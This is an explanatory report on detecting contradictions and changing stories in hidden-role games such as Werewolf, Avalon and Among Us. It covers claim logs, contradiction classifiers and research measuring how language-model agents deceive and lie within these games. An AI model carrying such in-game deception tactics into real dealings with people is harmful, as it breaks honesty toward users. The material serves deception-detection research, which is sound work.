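# Contradictions and changing stories as signs of deception in hidden-role games

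## What does a consistency auditor look for, and what counts as an inconsistency?

In hidden-role games, some players secretly belong to an opposing side, and the others must find them by talking and voting. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in the mid-1980s as a psychology student at Moscow State University. Andrew Plotkin gave it a werewolf theme in 1997, and many groups now play it as Werewolf. The board game Avalon and the video game Among Us work the same way. In this report, deceivers are players whose secret role rewards misleading the group (werewolves, mafiosi, impostors). Honest players are everyone on the uninformed or good side, although they also conceal and misstate things.

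A common way to look for deceivers is to listen for contradictions and changing stories. A consistency auditor is a person, program or language model that does this systematically, comparing what a player says and does over time and reporting the conflicts. Its value depends on whether deceivers contradict themselves more often than honest players do, and by how much. Answering that requires a definition of inconsistency, which the rules of the games make less obvious than it sounds.

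### How the games work

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact version of Werewolf played by language models, and its rules are a good example. Eight players each receive a secret role. Four are villagers, two are werewolves, one is the Seer and one is the Doctor. At night the werewolves agree on a victim, the Doctor chooses one player to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. In the morning everyone finds out whether somebody died, but nothing else about the night. The players then argue and vote. A majority exiles one player, and without a majority nobody leaves. The village wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. Groups differ on whether they reveal a dead player's role, which matters to an auditor because a revealed role settles many earlier claims.

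Each night the Seer learns a fact that no other villager knows, but if the Seer announces it, the werewolves learn whom to kill next. So a Seer often waits, and may pose as a plain villager in the meantime.

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes the rules of Avalon, a game in which no players are eliminated. Players propose teams for a series of missions and vote on them openly. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure, but good players must choose success. Evil wins if three missions fail. If good wins the missions, evil can still win by correctly naming Merlin, a good player who has known who the evil players are from the start.

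In Among Us, players move around a map, where crewmates do small tasks while impostors try to kill them unseen. *Lies We Can See* (2026) uses games of eight players, two of them impostors. Players hold discussions in meetings, which a player calls after finding a body or by pressing an emergency button. Each meeting ends in a vote that can eject one player. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win by matching the crewmates in number.

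These differences change the evidence available to an auditor. The game record, the public facts no player can dispute, consists of votes and deaths in Werewolf, and of team proposals, team votes and mission results in Avalon. Because no player leaves an Avalon game, everyone's statements run from the first round to the last. Among Us players mostly argue about where people were, which has a definite answer, but only the players who were in the room saw who was there.

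### False statements, deceptive intent and hidden roles

An auditor keeps a claim log, a dated list of every claim a player has made. A claim is one checkable assertion with a speaker, a subject, a content and a time, such as "I voted against Cara yesterday". A remark like "I have a bad feeling about this" hardly counts, because there is little in it to check. The auditor compares the claims with each other and with the game record, and may then flag the player as suspicious. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, name two things worth tracking: whether a player votes consistently given who is on the proposed team, and whether the player's arguments conflict with one another. They thought Avalon would be a hard test for language models because they expected such signs to emerge only over several rounds,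 but they had not measured how long the signs took to emerge.

A flag can mean that a player said something false, meant to mislead, or holds a deceiver's role. Any of these can be true without the others. If Ana, a villager, misremembers and says that Ben voted for Cara yesterday when he voted for Dan, her statement is false, but she isn't trying to fool anyone. A werewolf who truthfully points out that Ben switched his vote at the last moment, in order to get Ben exiled, is trying to mislead without saying anything false. A Seer who says "I'm just a villager" is lying deliberately, but to help the good side.

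*Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) defines deception as deliberately leading someone to believe something the deceiver does not believe. By that definition, whether a statement is true does not settle whether it is deceptive. A contradiction by itself shows only that at least one of the claims is false. It does not show which one, why the player said it, or which side the player is on. An auditor has to infer each of these, and any of those inferences can be wrong.

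Players can deceive while saying little that is false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) simulated 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with copies of the language model Llama 3.2 as players. Deceptive speech consisted mostly of equivocation, meaning vague or hedged statements, and outright falsehood was rare. An auditor gets little from a sentence like "I was somewhere around Electrical, I think", because almost nothing could contradict it. Since every player was the same fairly weak model, the proportions may well differ for people and for stronger models, but a deceiver who avoids definite claims still gives an auditor nothing to compare.

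Agarwal and colleagues sort deception in Werewolf into omission (withholding something relevant), distortion (bending a true fact), misdirection (drawing attention elsewhere) and fabrication (inventing something). Fabrication reliably puts a false claim in the log. Distortion sometimes does, and omission and misdirection need not. They also had each speaker privately mark whether its own statement was deceptive. Werewolves marked 56 of 74 statements (76%) and villagers marked 107 of 150 (71%). I would be cautious about concluding from these similar rates that intent to deceive hardly separated the two sides. The villagers counted hedges and cautious omissions as deception, and the paper's abstract gives a much lower figure for werewolves, 31% of turns, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

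Research data also often fail to separate a player's role from whether a particular message is deceptive. Clay and colleagues wanted to detect deceptive messages, but they trained three of their classifiers on Mafia transcripts that recorded only each player's role. They therefore labelled everything a mafioso typed as deceptive, including small talk. They tested on Avalon games from Stepputtis and colleagues, who had labelled individual messages but annotated deception strategies only for evil players. A good player's cover story would then seem to count as truthful, although Clay and colleagues chose Avalon partly because good players also have reason to lie. They also report that they struggled to label the messages themselves. A score for "detecting deception" in one of these games may therefore measure how well a classifier identifies roles or how well it identifies deceptive messages,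 and the two kinds of score are not comparable.

### Four kinds of consistency

Psychologists who study police interviews classify consistency by what the interviewer compares. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) defines four kinds, all with counterparts in games.

An account has within-statement consistency when its parts agree with each other. A Werewolf player breaks it by saying, in one speech, "I never suspected Dan, and I voted for him because I was sure he was a wolf." An attentive auditor can catch this without remembering anything the player said earlier.

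Between-statement consistency is agreement between accounts the same person gives at different times. A player who claims to be a villager on the first day and the Doctor on the third is inconsistent in this sense. The distinction between this and within-statement consistency is partly a convention. In *The devil is in the detail*, Hudson, Vrij and colleagues took two accounts from each participant with a short break between them, and classed the comparison as within-statement because both accounts came from one session. In a game, the simplest rule is to treat each speaking turn as one statement throughout.

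Within-group consistency is the agreement between different people's accounts of the same event. *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* (Sporer and Masip, 2023) retells an old example, the biblical story of Susanna. Two elders accuse her of adultery in a garden. Daniel asks them separately which tree they saw her under, and one says a mastic tree while the other says a holm oak. An equivalent in Among Us would be two players who vouch for each other, but one says they were both in Storage during the kill and the other says they were both in the Cafeteria.

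This comparison is weaker in games for two reasons. First, players in a meeting hear each other and can fit their answers together. Daniel could separate the elders, and the group studies of consistency that Vernham and colleagues review also interviewed members one at a time. Second, Daniel knew which two men claimed to have seen the same thing, but a Werewolf auditor does not know who the two werewolves are and can compare partners only after a role is revealed. The auditor can instead look for conflicts between rivals. If the game has one Seer and two players claim the role, at least one claim is false, though the conflict alone does not show which.

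Statement-evidence consistency is the agreement between what a person says and what the investigator can establish independently. A player who says "I voted to keep Cara" when the record shows a vote to exile her has contradicted the evidence. Although the record is beyond dispute, this check is less useful against a careful deceiver in a game than in an interrogation. An interrogator can withhold evidence until the suspect has committed to a story, but votes and deaths in a game are public immediately, so the deceiver can build a story around them. Sightings in Among Us are a mixed case. What Ben saw in Electrical is evidence for Ben, but it is only a claim to everyone else because Ben may be the impostor.

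### What happens to a detail in the retelling

An auditor can compare two accounts detail by detail. Hudson and colleagues sort details into four categories, which they credit to *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013). A repetition is a detail that appears in every account. An omission is a detail from the first account that is missing from a later one. A reminiscence, which some deception researchers call a commission, is a detail that is new in the later account. A contradiction is a later detail that conflicts with an earlier one.

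Suppose Ben says in the first Among Us meeting that he did a task in Storage, Cara was with him, and he then walked to Electrical. In the second meeting, he says he did a task in Storage, noticed Dan by the door, and then walked to the Cafeteria. The task in Storage is a repetition, leaving out Cara is an omission, and adding Dan is a reminiscence. The two destinations contradict each other if Ben is describing the same walk both times.

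Only the last of these changes is a contradiction in the strict sense, two claims that cannot both be true. The loss of Cara and the arrival of Dan are story changes: the later account differs from the earlier one, but both could be accurate. ("Omission" here means a dropped detail, whatever the motive, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use the word for deliberate withholding.)

Memory research gives good reason to keep contradictions, omissions and additions apart. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment in which Gilbert and Fisher had people recall an event twice and varied the retrieval cues, the prompts that help a memory surface. It reports that details people gave both times were accurate in 95% of cases, details they later omitted in 93%, and details they added in 87%. Contradictory details were rare and were accurate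 in only 49% of cases. Omitted and added details were therefore nearly as reliable as repeated ones. The 49% may look worse than it is. If the count included both versions of each contradictory detail, about half would be the best possible result, because both versions cannot be right.

Hudson and colleagues dropped contradictions from their analysis because they rarely occur in experiments of this type. An auditor that counts only strict contradictions may find very little, but one that counts every story change will also pick up many that come from ordinary remembering. Omissions are especially easy to misread in games. A suspect has a reason to repeat each detail when the police ask for the whole story again, but a player with half a minute to answer an accusation about something else does not. An omission is therefore informative only when the player has answered much the same question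 twice.

Sporer and Masip trace the idea that liars contradict themselves to the Roman orator Quintilian, who repeated the proverb that a liar should have a good memory. Fisher and colleagues note that a good liar may instead just repeat the earlier story, and so be more consistent than someone telling the truth. Which effect is stronger is a question for experiments.

### Innocent reasons for a change

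Honest people change their accounts for ordinary reasons. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists forgetting, a change of interviewer, different questions and new cues that help them remember among the causes. Games add other causes. Even a direct contradiction may have a plausible explanation once somebody asks about it, and an inconsistency in one part of an account does not make the rest false.

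The plainest innocent reason for a contradiction is that an honest player has to hide their role. A Seer who claims to be a villager and later reveals the truth has made two incompatible claims about the same fact, and has played well. In the games of Agarwal and colleagues, the other players' average suspicion of the Seer was 57.2% before the Seer revealed information and 48.5% afterwards, so the Seer seems to have looked more suspicious while staying silent. Across whole games, the Seer (55.1%) and the Doctor (60.8%) both drew more suspicion than the werewolves (53.3%). The players were language models judging each other, with only a few dozen statements for each special role, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they do show that a group can badly misread an honest player who has something to hide.

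An auditor cannot excuse every late role claim, because a werewolf under pressure can also announce "I'm actually the Seer". The log will then contain the same pair of claims as when a real Seer reveals their role late. The details that come with the announcement can separate the two cases. A real Seer can report whom they inspected each night and what they learned, and later deaths may confirm or refute those results. An auditor does better to record the change of role as an open question and test the new story than to treat the change itself as proof that the player is a werewolf.

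Jokes can also create apparent contradictions. A player who says "Yes, you got me, I'm the werewolf" to general laughter, then denies being a werewolf ten minutes later, has contradicted themselves only if the first statement is taken literally. Transcripts often omit the laughter that would show it was a joke.

Some inconsistencies are slips of memory. Sporer and Masip cite the nineteenth-century jurist Mittermaier, who argued that a witness who confuses seven o'clock with half past seven may simply have forgotten, but one who cannot say whether the victim was alive in the morning or the afternoon should arouse suspicion. Similarly, a Werewolf player could easily forget who spoke third on the first day, but forgetting whom they voted to exile an hour ago is harder to excuse. Sporer and Masip offer such rules as hypotheses worth testing, not as established cues. A language model playing the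 game may also make something up without any strategic purpose. Agarwal and colleagues had speakers explain their self-assessments partly to separate deliberate deception from mistakes and hallucination.

The last innocent cause is a change of mind, which is where auditors are most likely to make a logical error by seeing a contradiction that isn't there. Honest players are supposed to revise their opinions, sometimes sharply, as votes and deaths come in. Agarwal and colleagues track suspicion with a formula in which new suspicion equals 0.7 times the suspicion that the latest statement arouses, plus 0.3 times the old suspicion. On a scale from 0 for full trust to 1 for certainty of deception, an observer who starts at 0.3 and rates the next statement at 0.9 moves to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, so a single statement is enough to turn trust into distrust. If that observer says "I trust Dan"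 before the statement and "I think Dan is a wolf" after it, the two claims don't contradict each other, because each truthfully reports what the observer thought at the time.

If the observer says afterwards, "I have been suspicious of Dan from the start," that claim about the past contradicts an earlier statement in the log. The auditor therefore has to note two times for a claim about an opinion: when the player spoke, and which moment the player was speaking about. "I trust Dan" on the first day and "I distrust Dan" on the second can both be true, because they concern different moments. If the player instead says "I already distrusted Dan yesterday" on the second day, the two statements contradict each other, because both concern the first day.

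Even then, the conflict has more than one explanation. The player may be misrepresenting their earlier view to seem prescient, which honest players also do, or may not have voiced a real suspicion on the first day. Stepputtis and colleagues could examine such cases more closely because their data include the players' beliefs about each other's roles at several points in the game. An ordinary auditor has only the players' public statements and votes.

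### Measuring an auditor

Four measures describe how well an auditor's flags match the hidden roles. Recall is the share of deceivers it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest players it flags. Precision is the share of flagged players who are deceivers, which depends on how common deceivers are (the base rate) as well as on the auditor. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on deceivers and the accuracy on honest players, so guessing between the two labels gives 50%. The table shows invented counts for ten games with eight players and two deceivers each.

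| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceivers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest players | 18 | 42 | 60 |

Recall here is 12/20, or 60%, and the false-positive rate is 18/60, or 30%. Precision is 12/30, or 40%, so most of the flagged players are honest. Balanced accuracy is 65%, the average of the 60% recall and the 70% of honest players who weren't flagged. Plain accuracy, the share of all players classified correctly, is 54/80, or 67.5%, but an auditor that never flagged anyone would score 75%. ModernBERT, one of the classifiers that Clay and colleagues tested on Avalon messages, labelled every message truthful when it saw the messages without their history. Because 82% of the messages were truthful, it scored 82% on plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy was 50%.

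## How does an auditor find contradictions in a transcript?

An auditor can find contradictions by breaking the transcript into claims, choosing which claims to compare, and testing those pairs. This works better than comparing whole speeches, which reveals little because a single speech can contain an alibi, an accusation, a role claim and a joke. In an invented game of Werewolf, for example, Ana says "I'm just a villager" on the first day, and Cleo says "I trust Dan." On the second day, Ana says "I'm the Seer. I checked Ben last night, and he's a wolf." Cleo says "I've suspected Dan from the start."

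### From speech to claims

If people play the game aloud, the auditor first needs an accurate transcript. For *Beyond Survival* (2025), Song, Huang and colleagues transcribed more than 80 televised games of Werewolf. On a four-hour sample, their transcription software got 8.1% of the words wrong, or 4.9% after correction with a word list. Most such errors are harmless, but omitting the word "not" reverses a claim.

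The auditor then splits each utterance into claims. Ana's second speech contains three: her role, what she did last night, and what Ben is. For each claim, the auditor records who made it and when, whom it is about, which moment it concerns, and how firmly the player committed to it.

| No. | Day spoken | Speaker | Subject | Claim | Time it concerns | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ana | Ana | is a villager | whole game | firm |
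| 2 | 1 | Cleo | Dan | Cleo trusts him | day 1 | firm |
| 3 | 2 | Ana | Ana | is the Seer | whole game | firm |
| 4 | 2 | Ana | Ana | inspected Ben | night before day 2 | firm |
| 5 | 2 | Ana | Ben | is a werewolf | whole game | firm |
| 6 | 2 | Cleo | Dan | Cleo suspects him | day 1 onwards | firm |

Filling in this table takes some interpretation. The auditor has read "he" in Ana's speech as Ben, "last night" as a particular night, and "from the start" as a period that begins on day 1. A mistake here can create a false contradiction. If the auditor took "he" to mean Dan, Ana would seem to have accused Dan, and anything kind she later said about him would look like a reversal. The auditor also has to judge how firmly a player commits to a claim. If Cleo had said "I guess Dan's okay", the auditor would mark the claim as weak, and a later suspicion of Dan would hardly conflict with it.

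Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *QUACK*, automated this step for a game much like Among Us. They gave each utterance to the language model GPT-5.5 and had it return claims of five types:

- location: a player was in a room, or took a route through several rooms
- sighting: the speaker saw another player in a room
- activity: a player was doing a task, travelling or waiting
- accusation: the speaker suspects another player
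- defence: the speaker vouches for another player

The model had to leave out vague remarks, use one spelling for each room, list the rooms of a route in order, record the time phrase, and rate each accusation as strong, moderate or weak. A Werewolf auditor would also need role claims and reports of night actions. Yuan and colleagues didn't need these because their game has no Seer or Doctor.

Reducing speeches to claims also loses information. Song and colleagues tested something close to this step by giving six language models neutral summaries in place of players' speeches. The summaries kept the content, the speakers and the public actions. Five of the models improved on a combined score for voting and identifying opponents, by up to 6.9% of their original score. Song and colleagues think the summaries helped by removing imperatives, which a model may take as instructions. But the two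 models that gained the most also lost about 5% on questions about the speeches. An auditor should therefore keep the exact words next to each claim.

### Choosing which claims to compare

A log of n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The six claims above make 15 pairs, which is manageable, but the games that Yuan and colleagues ran with GPT-5.5 in every seat produced about 60 claims each, or 1,770 pairs. In most of those pairs, the two claims are unrelated. If six players made ten claims each, comparing each player's claims only with each other would leave 270 pairs. Also requiring both claims to be about the same subject reduces the number further.

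In the example, these two filters leave four pairs, three from Ana's claims about herself (1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4) and one from Cleo's claims about Dan (2 and 6). Fewer comparisons also mean fewer chances for a false alarm, which affects how suspicious an auditor should be of a conflict.

A filter can discard a real conflict, though. Only the Seer can inspect anyone, so claim 4 is incompatible with claim 1. If the auditor had merged claims 4 and 5 into a single entry about Ben, the subject filter would have dropped the comparison with claim 1. It is safer to record what a player says they did as a claim about that player, even when the sentence is mainly about someone else.

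The auditor also compares different players' claims to the same unique role, and their accounts of the same event. Comparing each player's statements only with one another would miss conflicts between rivals, such as Ben answering another player's Seer claim by saying that he is the real Seer.

### Three ways to test a pair

The simplest test is a fixed rule. Roles in this version of Werewolf never change, so two different role claims by one player conflict no matter when the player made them. Opposite opinions conflict only if they concern the same moment, and claims 2 and 6 both cover day 1. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and the reason for each answer is easy to see. But they only cover situations someone has written a rule for, and they can't correct a mistake in the log.

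An auditor can use a trained classifier to look for contradictions directly in the sentences. The method comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers applied it to conversation because chatbots kept contradicting themselves. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bot that says it is a stay-at-home mother and then says it has no children yet. They paid online workers to continue existing conversations with a line that contradicted something earlier, and collected 17,713 contradictory conversations. They added an equal number of consistent ones and trained several classifiers, the best of which used a language model called RoBERTa.

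Nie and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a conversation to the classifier. One was to supply the whole conversation as a block. The other was to pair the newest utterance with each earlier utterance by the same speaker and keep the highest score:

P(contradiction) = max over i of f(uᵢ, uₙ)

Here uₙ is the newest utterance, uᵢ is any earlier utterance by the same speaker, and f is the classifier's score for whether the two conflict. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as a contradiction. The highest-scoring pair also shows the auditor which earlier line was flagged as contradicting the new one.

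The block method did slightly better on conversations like those in the training data, with 97% accuracy against 93% for the pair method. Nie and colleagues then removed the contradictions by deleting the earlier lines that the final utterance contradicted. On these edited conversations, the block method was right only 34% of the time, against 78% for the pair method. It had apparently learned what a contradicting line usually sounds like, without reliably checking it against the earlier conversation. The pair method also did better on conversations between people and chatbots, at 85% against 70%.

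All of these figures come from test sets chosen to suit the question, and in most of them half the examples are contradictions. In the unselected chatbot conversations, people had marked only 381 contradictions in 8,933 utterances. The pairwise classifier found 74% of them, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, which means about 283 correct alarms and 900 false ones. It also flagged 5.5% of the lines typed by the human participants, who had no secret role to hide.

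In a hidden-role game, the classifier also can't tell whom "he" refers to if another player supplied the name, because it receives only two utterances by one speaker, a limit Nie and colleagues acknowledge. It may also treat "I trust Dan" and "Dan is a wolf" as a contradiction even if the speaker made the statements a day apart and new evidence emerged in between. An auditor could reduce both problems by adding names and dates to the utterances before comparing them. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes a later detector that also works on pairs of utterances but learns from contradictions that language models wrote. Chatbot mistakes and contradictions written on request may differ from those of a player who is trying not to be caught, so either detector may score differently on game transcripts.

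The third option is to ask a general language model to judge. It can read a long stretch of transcript and use the context to work out pronouns, dates and jokes. It is less clear how often its judgement is right. In the deception reasoning task of Song and colleagues' benchmark, a model must find the logical error in a player's statement or the place where it conflicts with the facts. Each question has nine options, so guessing gives 11%. Of the 15 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 69.5%, while GPT-5 scored 52.5% and GPT-5 nano 23.3%. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

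Gemini's lead also deserves some doubt, because Song and colleagues used the same model to generate the questions and the wrong options. Not all the questions test for contradictions, either. One of their examples asks what deception lies behind Player 3's emotional decision to support Player 6, and the options are mostly theories about motives. The question also assumes there is a deception to find. An auditor has no such hint, and this task can't measure how often a model would find fault with an honest speech.

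Even if one judge is accurate, another might reach different verdicts. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested three language models as auditors of interactive stories. In each story, a narrator model described a world based on a film synopsis, while another model played a character who tried to upset the plot. The auditor kept a ledger of established facts and compared every new passage with it. There was a conflict if, for example, a character stood on a bridge and then appeared in a doorway without explanation. Since auditor models sometimes raise false alarms, a conflict only counted if a second check confirmed it. The auditor marked outdated facts instead of deleting them, which would be sensible for a claim log too.

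When GPT-4o mini narrated 100 stories, the three auditors reported factual conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67% of them. They reported broken plot rules, such as a betrayal that happens before the alliance it betrays, in 26%, 32% and 41%. The similar totals for factual conflicts don't show that the auditors flagged the same stories, since 60 stories and 67 stories out of 100 could have as few as 27 in common. Ma and colleagues also report correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between auditors, but these seem to compare summary figures, not individual verdicts.

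Human experts who reviewed 100 final results disputed only four. All four were borderline cases in which something in the story had changed or a character had learned something new. An auditor faces the same difficulty when a player changes their mind after a vote.

### Ana's conflict and Cleo's

When a test finds a conflict, the auditor stores the reasons with the verdict: the numbers of the two claims, their exact words, the rule or explanation that makes the claims incompatible, and any innocent explanation not yet ruled out. Other players can then check the conflict themselves instead of trusting a label such as "Ana: inconsistent".

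| | Ana | Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1 and 3 (also 1 and 4) | 2 and 6 |
| Why they conflict | Ana has only one role | both describe Cleo's view of Dan on day 1 |
| Innocent explanation | a Seer hides their role to stay alive | Cleo hid her suspicion, or misremembers it |
| What could test it | Ben's role, other Seer claims, later inspections | Cleo's reasons, her other remarks about Dan |

Ana's two conflicts come from a single change of story, so the auditor should count them as one. The innocent explanation is strong because, under the rules, a real Seer has reason to hide at first and good reason to speak up after finding a werewolf.

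A werewolf posing as the Seer would leave the same log, so the auditor should test Ana's report about Ben. If the village exiles Ben and he turns out to be a villager, Ana's report was false, and a real Seer would have no reason to invent it. If he is a werewolf, Ana becomes more credible, though she could still be a werewolf who accused a partner to win the village's trust.

The innocent explanations for Cleo's change of story are weaker. No role required her to say that she trusted Dan. She may have doubted him privately and wanted to avoid a quarrel, or she may now remember a vague unease as a firm suspicion. She may also have used "from the start" loosely to mean "since this morning". These explanations are believable, but nothing in the game's rules makes any of them especially likely. A werewolf would also have a motive to change her story this way, because claiming early doubts would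 make a late attack on Dan look less opportunistic.

The auditor can ask Cleo what made her suspicious on the first day and compare her answer with what she said at the time, and perhaps with her vote that day. Even if she has no good answer, this shows only that she probably misdescribed her earlier opinion. How much suspicion that should raise depends on how often honest players do the same.

### Checking claims against a complete record

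In *QUACK*, the auditor has far better evidence than any player. Six vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, move around a map of ten rooms and hold meetings as in Among Us. One of them is an impostor. Each player sees only what is nearby, while the game software records everyone's location and actions at every tick, the game's unit of time.

Once GPT-5.5 has extracted the claims, a program uses fixed rules to check them against this record. It first turns phrases such as "this round" into a range of ticks. For a location claim, it checks whether the player was in the room during that time; for a sighting, whether the two players could see each other; and for an activity, whether the record contains the task or movement. It then labels each claim true, false, near miss, wrong room or unverifiable. A near miss is a claim about duration, such as "I was there the whole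 time", that was true only briefly. Wrong room means that what the player described did happen, but in another room.

For each accusation, the auditor also checks whether the accused player was the impostor and where the accusation came from. The source may be the accuser's own observation, an earlier speaker in the same meeting who had named the same suspect, or neither.

Yuan and colleagues had a person check 200 random claims, and both the extraction and the verdict were right for 199 of them. A person also listed every claim in 20 random utterances, and GPT-5.5 had found 220 of the 223. These results are very good, but the measured rate of false claims can depend heavily on which model extracts them. In one set of 30 games, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted 71.6 claims per game, compared with 60.4 for GPT-5.5. The share of the crew's location and sighting claims that proved false was 12.4% with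 GPT-5.5 and 21.4% with Opus. Both sets of claims were checked with the same rules, so the whole difference comes from how the two models turned speech into claims. The sources of accusations hardly changed.

The full experiment had 270 games, 30 for each of the nine ways to assign GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to the crew and the impostor. Yuan and colleagues looked for four kinds of failure.

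| Failure | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial hallucination | the crew's checkable location and sighting claims that were false or named the wrong room | 15.1% |
| Unsupported accusation | accusations with neither the accuser's own observation nor earlier testimony behind them | 11.5% |
| Deception collapse | the impostor's checkable claims that were false | 22.1% |
| | near misses as a share of the impostor's deceptive claims | 1.3% |
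| Language-action inconsistency | stated tasks and routes that conflict with the record | examples only, no separate rate |

In the paper's results, 15.1% is the average rate of false spatial claims over all 270 games, though the abstract attributes it to "the strongest agent". The crew that won most often, GPT-5.5, made false spatial claims 16.4% of the time, and 12.1% of its accusations were unsupported. The corresponding figures were 17.3% and 12.2% for Gemini, and 11.5% and 9.6% for Claude. Of all accusations, 45.0% rested on the accuser's own observation, 43.4% followed an earlier speaker, and fewer than half named the real impostor.

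Yuan and colleagues also report how many of all checkable claims were true for each role. The average was 76.8% for the crew and 62.6% for the impostor. Taken at face value, impostors made untrue claims 1.6 times as often as the crew (37.4% against 23.2%). The 15.1% for the crew and the 22.1% for the impostor can't be compared in this way, because the crew's figure covers only locations and sightings.

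The real gap is probably smaller. Every checkable claim is true, false, a near miss or in the wrong room, so the four shares should add up to 100%. But when Claude played every seat, the impostor's claims were 38.8% true and 11.2% false, with no near misses. It is unlikely that the other half all named the wrong room, because almost no claims did when Claude was the impostor against a Gemini crew. The averages probably counted games in which the impostor made no checkable claim as zero.

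In four of the nine pairings, the impostor's true and false shares add up to at least 96%, so this problem should hardly affect them. In these pairings, an average of 82.6% of the crew's claims were true, compared with 75.4% of the impostor's. Impostors therefore made untrue claims about 1.4 times as often as the crew, although the crew and the impostor were different models in all four pairings. Honest players still made many false claims about where they had been and whom they had seen.

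Yuan and colleagues conclude from the 1.3% that impostors lie crudely, since almost none of their lies are near misses. That conclusion seems too strong, because only claims about duration can be near misses. If an impostor who was alone in Electrical says "I was in Storage", the claim gets the verdict "false", even if the lie was sensible because Storage was empty and no other player could refute it.

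The same example shows why these rates don't apply to an auditor at the table. *QUACK* measures how often claims are false according to a complete record, which no player has. The impostor's lie about Storage contradicts nothing in the players' claim log. But a crew member who misremembers a sighting may contradict an honest witness and make both look suspicious. The measures don't separate falsehoods that another player's statement exposed from those that only the record could reveal.

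Yuan and colleagues also report that the crew ejected the impostor after 75.2% of the meetings in which the impostor told a checkable lie. They call this lie detection, but the players may have voted the impostor out for other reasons. Without the rate for meetings in which the impostor told no such lie, the figure can't show that the lie made a difference.

### An auditor inside a player

A player auditing the others cannot see the hidden record. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes a Mafia-playing agent that won an open competition for AI agents at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. On each turn, the agent uses one call to a language model to write a private review of the game, including contradictions and each player's likely role. It uses a second call to produce a statement or a vote based on that review. Later versions also keep a written profile of each player's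 claims, past votes and apparent consistency, and a graph of who accuses, defends and votes for whom.

Arya and colleagues tested the agent on 13 difficult game positions and measured the share of roles it identified correctly. Adding the profiles and the graph raised that share from 62% to 74% with GPT-5 mini, from 74% to 78% with GPT-5, and from 78% to 82% with Kimi K2. Memory seems to help, but Arya and colleagues point out that 13 positions are very few. They also added the profiles and the graph together, so we can't credit the improvement to contradictions alone.

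One example is a conflict between rivals. Two players claim to be the Detective, Mafia's equivalent of the Seer, and each says the other is Mafia. Two more players claim to be the Doctor. The first says they protected the second Detective, and the other says they protected themselves, which would explain why nobody died that night. At least two of the four must be lying, even though no player has contradicted themselves. The agent found it suspiciously convenient that the first Doctor's story supported the second Detective, and correctly concluded that those two were partners in the Mafia.

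In another position, Player 1 claims to be a villager but talks about "investigating" someone, which a villager can't do. The agent flagged this conflict, which is the same kind as the one between Ana's claims 1 and 4. It also noted that Player 2 had cast an opportunistic vote and that Player 3 had said nothing, and it called for full role claims from both before voting. Arya and colleagues identify the Mafia player as Player 3, who had made no claims to compare.

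## How are a player's words compared with the player's actions?

A player who makes few claims still has to vote, and in some games also has to propose teams or go on missions. An auditor can compare these actions with what the player says. The game records many actions directly, so the harder part is working out what the player's words committed them to.

### Votes, promises and secret moves

The simplest comparison is between a stated suspicion and a vote. Suppose Ben says "I'm certain Dan is a wolf" and then votes to exile Cara. The auditor checks the vote against the last suspicion Ben voiced before it, since Ben may have changed his mind during the discussion, and notes the mismatch. Ben can suspect Dan and still vote for Cara, so the mismatch isn't strictly a contradiction. If nobody else would exile Dan and Cara was Ben's second choice, voting for her was a sensible way to reach a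 majority.

A promise commits a player to more than other statements do. If Ben says in Avalon "I'll approve any team with Cleo on it" and then rejects one, he has broken his word. The auditor has to log any conditions along with the promise. If Ben says "I'll vote for Dan unless he explains himself", Ben can decide what counts as an explanation, so almost any vote would be consistent with his promise.

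Some actions are secret, but their results are public. Suppose Ben and Cleo go on a two-person Avalon mission, and it fails with one vote for failure. Both say they chose success. Good players can only choose success, so at least one of the two is evil and is lying. If Ben is good, he knows that Cleo is evil, but the other players can't tell which of them to believe. A successful mission doesn't prove that the players on it are good, because evil players may choose success too.

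Combining the results of several missions can reveal more. If two of five players are evil and a second two-person mission, by Ana and Dan, also fails, each pair must contain exactly one evil player. The fifth player is therefore good, even if she has said nothing.

In Werewolf, players can check a Doctor's claims in a similar way. If protection always works, a player who claims to have protected Ben on the night he died is lying or mistaken. If nobody died, a claim of protection is much harder to test, since a werewolf can name any living player as the one they saved.

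### When does a promise count as broken?

Comparing a promised amount with the actual amount requires some tolerance, whereas a vote either matches a promise or doesn't. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets such a tolerance for a game in which five language-model agents contribute to a common pool. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in. The pool grows by 60%, and the agents share it equally. Each token therefore returns 1.6/5 = 0.32 tokens to the agent who gave it, so every agent does best by keeping its tokens while the others contribute. In most versions of the game, the agents can announce their contributions beforehand.

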